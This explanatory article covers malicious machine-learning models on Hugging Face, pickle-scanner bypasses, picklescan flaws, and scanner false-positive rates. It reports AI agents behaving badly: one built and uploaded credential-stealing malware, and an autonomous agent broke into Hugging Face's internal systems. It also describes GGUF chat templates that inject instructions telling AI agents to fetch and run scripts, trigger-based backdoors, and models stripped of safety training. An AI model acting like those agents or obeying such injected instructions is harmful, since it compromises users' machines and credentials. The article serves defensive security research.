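Removal is the strongest response, and only the hub or the owner can do it. Hugging Face disabled access to a repository that imitated an OpenAI model to steal data, but only after it had been downloaded 244,000 times, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face can also act quickly. In November 2026, JFrog discovered an account publishing models designed to steal credentials, and Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories on the day the first malicious model appeared, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

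On 27 November, a researcher publicly described five other malicious models that were still online. Two days later, the German web magazine Dr. Web reported that the hub had blocked them (Dobler, 2026, *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware*). Removing a model stops new downloads from the hub but doesn't affect the copies people already have.

Removing a flagged model from one hub doesn't remove copies on other hubs. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) noted that one of the two accounts behind five poisoned Hugging Face models had put a related model on Ollama, another model-sharing service. Outside scanners don't necessarily cover every hub. JFrog's manual lists Hugging Face as the only public model repository its scanner supports.

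### What a clean label leaves out

A clean label means the scanners found nothing they recognise as dangerous in the files they examined, but the model can still harm its user in several ways.

One way a repository can run code without a pickle file is by including Python files that define how the model works. Its configuration file can direct the loading program to these files. Hugging Face's model library, transformers, runs them only if the user sets an option called `trust_remote_code`. The code can then run before the program reads any weights, so storing the weights in safetensors doesn't prevent it.

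One of the credential-stealing models of November 2026 had no weights, so there was no pickle to scan, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. By then, JFrog's scanner had been reading configuration files on the hub for more than a year.

Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. The flaws let a malicious repository bypass the safeguard against custom code and run code on any machine that loaded the repository.

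Formats other than pickle also carry risks. GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers, contains a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) found templates that secretly added instructions to the conversation. Some told the model to begin every answer with a command that the user might copy and run. Others told AI agents to download and run a script. The template relies on the user or the agent to run system commands, so it does not have to run any itself.

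Two of these models also had a malicious program attached after the last tensor, where the loading software never reads. In one, the program was compressed, and Düzgün warns that antivirus programs do not recognise it in that form. A safetensors loader would reject a file with extra bytes at the end. But safetensors models also come with chat templates, usually in a separate file, so changing the format would block the attached program but not an attack through the template.

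A scan result applies only to the version that was scanned. The account behind these two models first uploaded them with the hidden program, then added the harmful template instructions days later. A user who always downloads the latest version may therefore get files that differ from the ones they checked. Users can avoid this by setting the library to download one particular commit.

Finally, these scanners don't test how a model behaves. JFrog warns of models with hidden backdoors that return the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a certain trigger. An import scan can't find a backdoor in the weights, because those are only numbers.

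Some model makers remove a model's safety training so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Hugging Face removed one offered for cyberattacks and left many others online. A malware scan cannot help decide which of these models to remove, since all of them could be in clean safetensors files.

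## What malicious models have been found on Hugging Face?

Investigators searching Hugging Face have each reported between five and about 400 malicious models. The hub now has more than three million models in total. Many of the malicious ones came from security researchers who wanted to show that an attack was possible. The clearest criminal attacks date from 2026, and several did not use pickle.

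### JFrog's search in early 2024

JFrog was independently monitoring uploads to Hugging Face a year before it supplied the hub with a scanner. In February 2024, *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* described JFrog's system, which scanned every new model several times a day. The system focused on PyTorch and Keras files because both formats are popular and researchers had already published ways to run code from them.

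JFrog counted about 100 models with "real, harmful payloads", after removing false positives. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, 95% of them were PyTorch models and the rest used Keras. About 20% opened a reverse shell. About half could hijack objects on the user's device, but that is too vague a category to infer what the models' creators wanted.

Not all of the hundred models that JFrog called harmful were hostile. JFrog writes in the same report that most "malicious" payloads on Hugging Face are attempts by researchers and bug bounty hunters to get code to run. One of its examples, `paclove/pytorchTest`, opens the calculator on a Mac. JFrog did not sort the hundred models by purpose, so it is unclear how many were attacks.

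### The model that opened a remote shell

JFrog's main example was `goober2`, a PyTorch model from a new account called baller423. Its author had used `__reduce__` to put a program into the file, and JFrog recovered the program with Fickling.

The program checks which operating system it is running on, then opens a reverse shell. On Linux or a Mac, it connects to an outside server, links that connection to its own input and output, and starts a command shell in the background. On Windows, it tries the server until it connects, then starts PowerShell, the Windows command tool, and passes text between PowerShell and the server.

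JFrog's report does not record which label Hugging Face had given `goober2`, only that the hub marks pickles that fail its scan as "unsafe".

The server's address belonged to KREONET, a South Korean research network, which JFrog took as a sign that researchers might be responsible. This is weak evidence, since a criminal can also work from a hacked university computer.

Soon after `goober2` disappeared, JFrog found the same payload in models from another account, star23. The copy in star23's `baller13` differed only in the address and port it connected to, and the new address belonged to a machine in a data centre. The model's page told people not to download it. JFrog again suspected that researchers were responsible, but said they should not publish a working exploit that connects to a real address.

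JFrog set up a decoy computer with fake credentials and typical data science software, then connected it to the operator's server to find out what the operator wanted. The connection ended after a day, and the operator sent no commands. The operator could have been a researcher who only wanted to see the connection work, or an attacker who recognised the decoy.

### MalHug's search of 705,991 models

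Later that year, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) described a larger search in *Models Are Codes*. Their system, MalHug, ran for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. In July 2024 they listed 760,999 models, or 705,991 after excluding those with restricted access. Of these, 133,058 contained only a description and a settings file. More than half of the models used a format based on pickle.

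For a PyTorch model, MalHug takes `data.pkl` out of the archive, lists its opcodes and looks for six that can import or call something. It then decompiles the file with Fickling and extracts any code passed to a suspicious function. Up to this point, the method is similar to that of the hub's scanners.

MalHug then follows data through the extracted code, a technique called taint analysis. This can show, for example, that the code reads the computer's environment variables, which often include access keys, and passes them to a function that contacts a website. Either step alone could be innocent, but together they look like theft. Separate text patterns catch shell commands and disguised code that taint analysis would miss. Finally, experienced researchers read the suspicious code and sorted it by purpose.

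Few of the imports that Zhao and colleagues found in pickled models deserved a closer look. They checked the arguments in 3,775 uses of `getattr` and found none that were malicious. The same list included only 78 uses of `exec`, `eval`, `os.system` and three rarer functions combined. The team also had to examine 72 Keras Lambda layers and 35 TensorFlow operations that can read or write files.

One study found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face, of which 76 used pickle and 15 used Lambda layers. But the 91 include proofs of concept, which are harmless and written by researchers to demonstrate an attack. The other main groups were models that gave an attacker remote control and models that stole sensitive information.

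Ten of the 91 models came from star23, the account JFrog had already investigated. Their reverse shells pointed to servers in several countries, including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland, and Zhao and colleagues suspected that the operator was using proxies to hide. The models carried the label "for research use", yet they connected to outside servers.

MalHug also examined 176,386 datasets, because at the time a dataset could include a Python script that ran when someone loaded it. Nine of these scripts were malicious. One, in the repository `Besthpz/best`, closed Chrome, decrypted the user's saved passwords and cookies, and sent them to a remote server. It is a much clearer case of crime than `goober2`, but it did not use pickle.

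The malicious models and scripts dated from March 2022 to June 2024, with the largest shares in the last two quarters. Zhao and colleagues took this as a sign of escalation. But the hub was also growing quickly, and older malicious files had had more time to disappear before anyone counted them, so the trend may be weaker than it looks.

### Finds of 2025 and 2026

When JFrog partnered with Hugging Face in March 2025, it announced that it had found 25 "zero-day" malicious models, a term that usually means a previously unknown threat. JFrog later counted 400 malicious models out of more than a million, a figure repeated in Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*. The security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious models that the hub had not flagged and named them nullifAI, though the one examined looked like a proof of concept, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*.

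The malicious models found in 2026 are easier to recognise as criminal. In October, Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the security firm Pluto Security had found fake copies of Qwen2, a popular Chinese language model, that mined cryptocurrency on the user's computer. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

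On 26 November, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found the five GGUF models with poisoned chat templates, which came from two accounts. The two models from the account Mir2k hid `ollie`, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mir2k uploaded them on 22 and 24 November. The account added the harmful template instructions on the 26th. The other account, timdedid, uploaded the three models that targeted AI agents. ThreatRoundup reports that these models' hidden instructions took effect whenever the user typed "What is".

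Two days before Düzgün's scan, JFrog caught an AI agent publishing malware. The agent, which used OpenAI's model GPT-5.4, uploaded a fake model called `llama-3.2-1b-tuned` that contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights. According to ThreatRoundup, the program ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds later and sent the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face, where JFrog found them. Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, uploaded the model without weights that drew no warning from the hub.

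Criminals also use Hugging Face as file storage. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, April 2026) describes a malicious JavaScript package whose operator kept malware on the hub and put stolen data in private datasets there. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* covers a similar case. Neither operator needed anyone to load a model, so these cases do not belong in a count of malicious models.

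### Demonstration, test or attack?

The malicious models found on Hugging Face fall into three groups. Researchers upload some to show that a model can run code, and others to test whether the hub's scanners flag them. Attackers upload the third group to run a payload on strangers' computers.

| Model or account | What it does | Most likely purpose | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| `paclove/pytorchTest` | Opens the calculator | Demonstration | The command is harmless |
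| `MustEr/m3e_biased` | Runs Python code through a module the hub's scanner overlooked | Test of the defences | JFrog says that its own team uploaded it |
| `baller423/goober2` | Opens a reverse shell | Unclear | The server was real, but on a research network |
| star23's models | Open reverse shells | Unclear | The servers were real, but the pages warned people off |
| `llama-3.2-1b-tuned` | Steals credentials | Apparent attack | It posed as a well-known model and sent real secrets out |
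| Mir2k's models | Deliver a Windows trojan | Apparent attack | The author hid the program and added the trigger later |

Investigators rely most on the payload to judge whether a model is only a demonstration. JFrog regards a program that contacts a server once or opens a web page as typical of a demonstration, and a reverse shell to a real address as a sign of something worse. Efforts to hide the program also suggest more than a demonstration, since someone showing that a model can run code has little reason to hide it. Mir2k added about half a megabyte of filler after the program in its first model, and Düzgün notes that a scanner reading only the last few kilobytes would miss the program.

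A payload that looks malicious may still come from a security researcher. In 2025, JFrog wrote that `vgg16_light`, which opens the Windows calculator, had "clear malicious intent". The model belongs to MustEr, the account JFrog's own researchers had used to upload `m3e_biased`. JFrog's product manual also lists `MustEr/gpt2-elite` as a malicious package that its scanner found, and Zhao and colleagues use the same model to show how MalHug decompiles a pickle. Their 91 models therefore probably include at least one upload by a security company.

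A scanner should flag such a file, but a file that proves a scanner works is no evidence that anyone is attacking users.

Tests are easiest to identify when the tester publishes the result, as Trail of Bits did with its undetected pickle. In 2024, the hub did flag malicious uploads by a researcher at the security firm Checkmarx, including one that used a debugging function he had reported to the makers of picklescan and ModelScan. Some academic researchers have built payloads into models that use unsafe formats, to compare the results with the hub's warnings. They measured how exposed users are and found no attackers.

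If nobody claims an upload, the code may not show whether it came from a researcher or a criminal, because both can use identical reverse shells. star23's warning is some evidence of harmless intent, but a criminal could write one too.

### Downloads, victims and removal

Download counts greatly overstate the number of victims. Düzgün put "2400+ Victims" in his title, but his figure is 2,428 downloads, and he explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. According to ThreatRoundup, the first Mir2k model accounted for 1,488 of these, the second for 458 and the three timdedid models for 482 together. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received the hidden program without the template that would have started it. With the later version, a user still had to copy the command from the model's answer and run it on Windows. Nobody has published how many people did.

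Attackers can also inflate like and download counts to make a model look popular. The fake OpenAI repository with 244,000 downloads had 667 likes, and most of the accounts that liked it appeared to be automated. Claw Times reports that HiddenLayer, which investigated the case, thought the download count might have been inflated too.

Reports of victims are rare. Several users complained about another star23 model, `baller8`, and JFrog concluded that they were victims, though they could have recognised the file as malicious without running it. JFrog had better evidence about the AI agent's malware, because the stolen data went to Hugging Face itself. ThreatRoundup writes that JFrog found no real victim of that malware, only the machine of the agent that had made it.

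The best-documented harm is a July 2026 breach of Hugging Face itself. An autonomous AI agent system broke into the company's internal systems with the help of a malicious dataset and stole credentials, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes two entry points and how the agent then moved between systems. The company found no evidence that the attacker had tampered with public models or datasets. Even a perfect pickle scanner for models would not have checked the dataset.

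A malicious model's time online depends largely on when somebody notices it. Hugging Face disabled the AI agent's 13 repositories within a day. The first Mir2k model was online for at most a week, since the hub had blocked all five poisoned models by 29 November. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), the timdedid model was still available on Ollama that day. Its page showed 173 downloads, and its hash matched that of the malicious file.

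Less conspicuous uploads have lasted longer. `baller13` was still online when JFrog published its report, and the hub blocked `baller8` only after several complaints. The oldest upload MalHug detected dates from March 2022, so at least one malicious file or proof of concept had apparently stayed online for about two years.

Removal may also be temporary. TechRepublic reports that when the repository with the Android malware disappeared in late December 2025, a new one with the same underlying code appeared almost at once. PCrisk's *Hugging Face Pushed Infostealer Via Fake OpenAI Repository* describes similar re-uploads after takedowns.

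### Why the counts do not add up

Adding JFrog's 100 models to MalHug's 91 would count some models twice. Both searches found star23's uploads, and both covered PyTorch and Keras models on Hugging Face during overlapping periods. JFrog's later totals of 25 and 400 may also include models from its first 100.

The searches also looked for different things. MalHug looked for harmful behaviour in pickles, Keras models and dataset scripts. Düzgün's tool detects poisoned templates and hidden bytes in GGUF files, so his five models don't indicate how many malicious pickles were online that day. Protect AI's 352,000 issues are an even worse measure of that number, because they include harmless models that can run code.

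Dividing each count by the number of models searched gives wildly different rates:

| Search | Malicious models | Models or repositories searched | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro, repeating JFrog | 400 | More than 1 million | Less than 1 in 2,500 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 91 | 705,991 | 1 in 7,758 |
| Düzgün | 5 | 3,273,389 | 1 in 654,678 |

Düzgün's rate is low partly because most of those repositories had no GGUF file. Faisal reports that 226,310 did, which raises the rate to about 1 in 45,000. MalHug's denominator is also inflated, because it includes 133,058 empty repositories. The numerators are a poor measure of the number of attackers, because one person can upload ten copies of a payload, as star23 did, and a researcher's test payload that only opens a calculator is counted the same as a trojan.

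All of these searches could also have missed malicious models. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their list of unsafe functions may be incomplete. They found no models with code disguised to evade static analysis, but could not rule them out. A search of a single day's files also misses models that the hub or their owners had already deleted.

A user's chance of attack depends on what they download, so even a complete count of malicious uploads would not measure it. A malicious model does no harm unless someone loads it, but a single fake of a popular model can reach thousands of people. Downloading a well-known model from its maker's own account carries a different risk from trying an "uncensored" version from an account created that week.

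## How did broken and oddly compressed files get past scanners?

In January 2025, two models on Hugging Face contained an ordinary reverse shell, and the hub had not flagged either as unsafe. ReversingLabs, which found the models, named the technique nullifAI because it got around the AI community's existing protections. The models' pickles were broken partway through and were stored in 7z archives instead of the ZIP archives that PyTorch writes.

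The 7z archive and the broken pickle were separate faults. The archive kept the scanner from finding the pickle, but it also kept PyTorch from opening the file. The broken pickle was more dangerous because Python runs every instruction before the break.

### The two nullifAI models

ReversingLabs lists two malicious files in each of two repositories, `glockr1/ballr7` and one from the account `who-r-u0000` whose name is a long row of zeros. The payload came at the start of the pickle, adapted to the victim's operating system and connected to the single server address that ReversingLabs lists. The pickle broke off shortly after the payload.

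Neither model imitated a popular one, so few people had a reason to download either, and ReversingLabs thought both looked like tests of a new attack method. The name `ballr7` resembles star23's `baller8` and `baller13`, which also opened reverse shells. This is weak evidence of a connection, since anyone could have copied the name, and ReversingLabs does not suggest one. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, lists the case in its catalogue of supply-chain compromises, but its entry, *nullifAI*, does not mention any victims.

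ReversingLabs reported the models to Hugging Face on 20 January, and the hub removed them in less than 24 hours. Hugging Face also changed picklescan to detect threats in broken pickles. Support for 7z archives followed in version 0.0.20, which piwheels dates to 12 February.

It is less clear what a visitor to the two pages would have seen. ReversingLabs writes only that Hugging Face had not flagged the models as "unsafe", so the files did not necessarily have an "ok" badge. If the scanner failed on these files, Hugging Face may have shown no badge beside them. A missing badge does not indicate that a file is safe, but few visitors would know that it could mean a failed scan.

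### An archive that PyTorch could not open

The version of picklescan in use that January could not read 7z archives. ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why the tool did not flag the two models. If so, the contents of the denylist made no difference, because picklescan never reached the pickle.

PyTorch's `torch.load` could not open the archives either. A user who loaded one of the models in the usual way would have received an error, and the payload would not have run. The payload would have run only if the user had unpacked the archive with another program and then loaded the pickle inside. An attacker could supply a script to do this, but the script itself could contain malicious code, which would make the pickle unnecessary.

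The archive therefore hid the payload but also protected most potential victims from it. This fits ReversingLabs' view that the uploader was testing a method, because checking whether the hub would notice a reverse shell in an unfamiliar archive did not require a working file.

Hugging Face still had good reason to scan 7z archives, because the hub accepts files for many programs and some other loader might open a 7z archive even though PyTorch does not. But supporting 7z would not have helped with the broken pickle inside.

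### A pickle that breaks too late

ReversingLabs tested the second fault with its own files. Its researchers made a pickle that wrote a short text file to disk when loaded. They then made a copy with a one-byte difference that broke the pickle just before its end.

picklescan gave the expected warning about the intact pickle. On the broken copy, it reported an error but no dangerous functions. Python's loader also stopped with an error on the broken copy, but by then the text file was already on the disk.

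CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable 'pickles'* quotes Karlo Zanki, the ReversingLabs engineer who described the case, on how picklescan and the loader differ. picklescan first checked that a pickle was valid and looked for dangerous functions only if it was. The loader works like an interpreter, executing each opcode as it reads it without first checking whether the rest of the file is valid.

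Suppose a pickle has five steps, and the fourth is invalid. The table compares the loader with two kinds of scanner.

| Step | Loader | Scanner that requires a valid file | Scanner that keeps what it has read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch a function | Fetches it | Reads the step | Records the import |
| 2. Supply an argument | Puts it on the stack | Reads the step | Records the argument |
| 3. Call the function | Calls it, so the payload runs | Reads the step | Records the call |
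| 4. Invalid | Stops with an error | Stops and discards its results | Stops and keeps its results |
| 5. Stop | Never gets here | Never gets here | Never gets here |
| Outcome | No model, but the payload has run | An error and no findings | An error and one dangerous import |

Both scanners read the same three valid steps. They differ only in what they do with that information after the error.

The steps a scanner reads before it hits an error in a pickle are good evidence of what will happen when the file is loaded, even though the file as a whole is invalid. Nothing later in the file can undo a call that the loader has already made. For many other kinds of file, discarding the partial result would be reasonable, because a program that cannot make sense of the end of a document may also have misunderstood the beginning.

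The position of the invalid step also matters. If it came second, the loader would stop before calling the function, and the payload would not run. A scanner that kept its results would still report the import. That warning would overstate the danger from this file, but it would be reasonable, since importing a module can run code and a model file has no good reason to import something dangerous.

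This attack is easier for the victim to notice than a payload hidden in a working model, because the victim gets an error message and no model. But the error looks like the result of a corrupted download, so the victim may download the file and try again, when a reverse shell from the first attempt could already be running.

Keeping partial results solves the problem only if the scanner and the loader stop at the same place. If the scanner cannot read the first step but the loader accepts it, the scanner has nothing to report, and the loader goes on to call the function.

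### When PyTorch is more forgiving than the scanner

Most of the picklescan flaws that two security companies reported later in 2025 were parser mismatches of this kind. According to JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), a scanner must interpret a file exactly as PyTorch would.

Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* describes four flaws, and JFrog found three more. picklescan's maintainer has fixed all seven.

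| Reported by | Class of error | Consequence | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonatype | Incomplete denylist | A model that installed a malicious package could pass | 0.0.21 |
| Sonatype | Trust in file extensions inside an archive | picklescan skipped a pickle that PyTorch could load | 0.0.22 |
| Sonatype | Inconsistent file names in a ZIP archive | picklescan stopped with an error, but PyTorch loaded the model | 0.0.23 |
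| Sonatype | Unexpected settings in a ZIP header | picklescan stopped with an error, but PyTorch loaded the model | 0.0.23 |
| JFrog | Trust in the model file's own extension | picklescan used the wrong reader and stopped with an error | 0.0.31 |
| JFrog | Wrong checksum in a ZIP archive | picklescan stopped with an error, but PyTorch loaded the model | 0.0.31 |
| JFrog | Denylist matched only exact module names | picklescan called a dangerous import "suspicious" | 0.0.31 |

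Two of the seven are problems with the denylist, and the other five are mismatches in how the programs find or open the pickle. Three of those five come from the ZIP format, which allows such mismatches. A ZIP archive records each file's name twice, once beside the file's data and once in a directory for the whole archive. It also stores a checksum for each file, a short number calculated from its contents that a program can use to detect damage.

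Python's standard ZIP reader refuses an archive if the two names stored for a file differ or the checksum is wrong. PyTorch has its own, less strict reader. According to GCVE, a database of security flaws, that reader still loaded models when these names did not match. JFrog found that PyTorch's standard builds turn off the checksum test.

Strict ZIP reading became a weakness in the scanner because it failed to scan files that its users could still load. In most programs, this strictness is useful because it protects people from damaged files.

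The maintainer responded to Sonatype's reports by making picklescan less strict. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-1945*, the fix replaced Python's ZIP reader with a custom one that tolerated the unexpected header settings, as PyTorch did. The new reader still rejected wrong checksums, which PyTorch also tolerated. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-10156 (GCVE-0-2025-10156)* (2025), the public record of JFrog's checksum flaw, links to the new reader's code as the vulnerable part.

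Updating picklescan separately for each kind of broken or oddly compressed file that PyTorch's loader accepts has the same drawback as extending a denylist. PyTorch can also change its reader, and picklescan would then have to change again.

The third flaw JFrog found made picklescan label a dangerous import "suspicious" instead of "dangerous". A module on picklescan's denylist can contain smaller modules, and picklescan did not recognise one of these as part of the listed module. The weaker warning could have let the model through on a hub where thousands of harmless models already had the "suspicious" label, and in a company that blocked only "dangerous" files.

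### How long the gaps stayed open

The fixes for the four flaws Sonatype found came out over 11 days. piwheels dates version 0.0.21 to 26 February 2025 and version 0.0.23 to 9 March. JFrog reported three more flaws on 29 June and says the maintainer fixed them on 2 September, more than two months later. piwheels dates the repaired version to 8 September.

GCVE (2025) published its record of the file extension flaw on 17 September, more than two months before JFrog wrote about all three flaws on 2 December. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains* then described them as zero-day flaws, but by December a fix had been available for about three months, so only people who had not updated were still at risk.

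The hub used picklescan, so even people who never installed it could depend on it. The mistake that Corgea described in the backward search for import names also let malicious pickles get past Hugging Face's online scanner, according to *PYSEC-2026-1788*, an entry in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software. The entry dates from 2026, but picklescan's maintainer had already fixed the flaw in version 0.0.27, released in August 2025.

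Sonatype gives the common advice to use several scanners instead of relying on picklescan alone. This helps if the scanners read files in different ways, but ModelScan drew heavily on picklescan, and both had the same flaw. Passing both is therefore weaker evidence that a file is safe than passing two unrelated scanners.

More flaws followed in 2026, including one that affected all versions of picklescan before 1.0.3, which came out on 16 February. According to GitLab's advisory database, picklescan and PyTorch could read the format number at the start of PyTorch's older files differently, so PyTorch could treat a file as normal even though picklescan did not recognise it. GitLab gives the flaw a medium severity score of 6.5 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for each of the three flaws that JFrog reported.

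Version 1.0.4 followed on 2 March and closed a gap in the denylist, according to AhnLab's *Picklescan Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53873)*. picklescan could read the pickle correctly but did not flag it as dangerous, so this flaw, like Sonatype's first, did not involve broken files.

Counts of picklescan's flaws vary widely. stack.watch's *Picklescan Mmaitre314 Picklescan* listed 7 for 2025 and 15 for the first part of 2026, though stack.watch warned that its database may list some under other names. A later count, *mmaitre314 picklescan Vulnerabilities*, listed 58 since the start of 2025. Exploit code was public for 54 of them, but none was in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

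The absence of known attacks is somewhat reassuring, but a successful bypass produces no warning, so the catalogue would include an attack only if someone noticed it another way. Researchers had begun to examine picklescan closely, and each missing denylist entry can get its own record, so the rising count doesn't prove that the scanner got worse.

In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) found 22 ways that five machine-learning frameworks could end up loading a pickle. Existing scanners entirely missed 19 of them.

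Even the pickle format lacks a complete specification. For *PickleFuzzer*, researchers worked out a grammar from existing programs, used it to generate test pickles, and compared how Python's different pickle implementations handled them. They found 14 discrepancies, four of which mattered for security, so a scanner that matches one implementation may disagree with another. Python's developers had released six fixes by the time the paper appeared.

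### Treating unreadable files as unverified

Scanner developers cannot foresee every mismatch, but a scanner can often detect that something has gone wrong. Picklescan stopped with an error in four of the seven flaws that Sonatype and JFrog reported, and also on ReversingLabs' broken pickle. The danger came from treating an unfinished scan as if it had found nothing.

Scanners should report unreadable files as unverified, never as clean. picklescan already makes this possible by returning a separate exit code when a scan fails, but the program that receives the code has to act on it.

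A newer scanner, *modelaudit-picklescan*, reports two separate results for every scan, according to its PyPI page. The status is complete, inconclusive or error, and the verdict is clean, suspicious, malicious or unknown. The scanner gives a clean verdict only if the scan was complete and found nothing, so an incomplete file, a timeout or an error in reading the pickle can never lead to one.

The tool's developers criticise other scanners for failing open, which means letting a file through when the check breaks down. They say their own scanner fails closed. That is a product description rather than a test, but with this design the scanner would either report the payload in a broken nullifAI pickle or return "unknown".

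The design also covers files too large to check in full. By default, the scanner reads up to a million opcodes and runs for at most an hour. After it reaches the opcode limit, it keeps looking for dangerous imports in up to 100 more mebibytes (about 105 million bytes) of the file. These limits prevent an attacker from keeping the scanner running indefinitely. But without the rule about incomplete scans, an attacker could also hide malicious code past the point where the scanner stops.

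A scanner that does not recognise an archive, such as a 7z file, may skip it without an error and report that it found nothing dangerous. That result is true but useless if the scanner examined no pickles. A scan should count as incomplete if the scanner cannot open an archive, or if it finds no pickle in a model file where it expected one.

The rule doesn't help with three of the seven flaws, because they produce no error. When picklescan skipped a pickle with an unfamiliar extension, it finished normally. Scans also finish without an error when the denylist lacks an entry or an import gets too weak a warning. To catch these, a scanner has to read more of the file or classify its contents more accurately.

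Hugging Face follows only part of the rule, because its website shows the same badge for a failed scan as for an unfinished one. Its documentation still described the badges this way in July 2026, a year and a half after nullifAI. With a separate label for failed scans, visitors would know that waiting a few more minutes will not help.

### What the rule costs in false alarms

Many files that a scanner cannot read are harmless. An upload may have stopped halfway, or an author may have used a new format or put a password on an archive. According to Safety CLI's copy of the release notes, picklescan 0.0.24 changed how the tool handles password-protected ZIP files so that it would "degrade gracefully". That is sensible as long as the user still learns that the contents were not scanned.

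Users lose little by refusing a broken pickle, because the loader cannot get a model out of it either. If the damage was accidental, the author needs to know about it anyway.

Blocking a file causes more disruption for users when PyTorch can open it but the scanner cannot. A model with a wrong checksum may work fine, so its users will see a block as a fault in the scanner. The author can often solve the problem by saving the model again in PyTorch's current layout. If an old repository no longer has anyone to do that, its users would have to find another copy or risk loading the unscanned file.

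The number of such files matters as much as the trouble each one causes. Cisco's figure is about 12,000 new models a day. If scans failed on one harmless model in a thousand, 12 models a day would be left unverified, and a small team could examine them. At one in a hundred there would be 120, and the hub would need to sort most of them automatically, for example by repeating timed-out scans before it showed a warning.

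JFrog recommends a stricter response for companies. If an automated scan fails for any reason, it advises them to remove the model at once and stop distributing it internally. Cloudsmith's sample rule has a similar effect.

Yet in the same article JFrog warns that overly strict allowlists slow down work and encourage developers to bypass security controls. Blocking files whose scans fail could have the same effect. An engineer who urgently needs a blocked model may download it at home or turn the check off. A company can reduce this risk by giving its staff a safe way to open unverified files. Sonatype suggests loading unavoidable pickles only in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited permissions.

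On a public hub, the wording of the label also matters. "Unsafe" implies that the author did something wrong, while "unverified" means only that the check did not work. But people will learn to ignore "unverified" too if it appears on thousands of harmless models with no explanation. A label that gives the reason would be more useful, since a password, a timeout and a broken pickle call for different responses.

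A scanner can sometimes tell accidental damage from tampering. modelaudit-picklescan has a separate warning for sequences of opcodes that no legitimate program would write. A file that only stops too early could get a milder label and a request for a new upload. A file with a dangerous import followed by a strange break, as in the nullifAI models, should get the stronger warning even though the scanner could not finish reading it.

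## How accurate are scanners, and do allowlists do better?

A scanner produces a false positive when it flags a harmless file, such as a YOLO model that uses `getattr` to rebuild itself, and a false negative when it misses a harmful file, such as one of the nullifAI models. The false-positive rate is the share of all harmless files that the scanner flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of all harmful files that it misses.

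A hub's scan totals don't show a scanner's error rates, because nobody has sorted all the hub's files into harmless and harmful ones. Protect AI counted 352,000 issues, for example, but nobody knows how many were false alarms or how many attacks its scanner missed. To measure these rates, researchers collect a few hundred files, decide which are malicious, and run the scanners on them.

### Why most flags are wrong

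Suppose a hub has 1,000,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. Its scanner catches 95% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless files | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags, fewer than 1 in 100, are correct. Harmless files outnumber malicious ones by almost 10,000 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless files produces far more flags than the malicious files do. Catching all 100 malicious files would hardly help, because 9,999 of the 10,099 flags would still be wrong.

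Reducing the false alarms helps much more. If further analysis removed 96% of them, about 400 would remain, and about 1 in 5 flags (95 of 495) would be correct. The five missed files would still go unflagged, since the extra analysis covers only files the scanner has already flagged.

A test on real uploads had a similar result. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran four static scanners (picklescan, ModelScan, Fickling and ModelAudit) on 10,000 models. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models. Ali and Case inspected these by hand and found that 8 were malicious, or about 1 in 71. A single scanner would have raised fewer false alarms than all four, but it might also have missed some of the malicious models.

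### JFrog's 96%

When JFrog's scanner joined Hugging Face in March 2025, the company used the same percentage for two different claims. It wrote that more than 96% of the models marked "unsafe" on the hub because of pickle scanning were false positives, and that its own analysis "eliminates 96% of current false positives" from the hub's scanners. JFrog's press release gave the second figure as "more than 96%".

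Suppose the hub's scanners flag 1,000 models and 96% of the flags are false positives. Then 960 of the models are harmless and 40 are malicious. If JFrog's analysis removes 96% of the false positives, 38 harmless models remain flagged alongside the 40 malicious ones, so about half of the remaining flags are correct. But both 96% figures may describe the same result, that JFrog re-examined the flagged models and cleared 96% of them.

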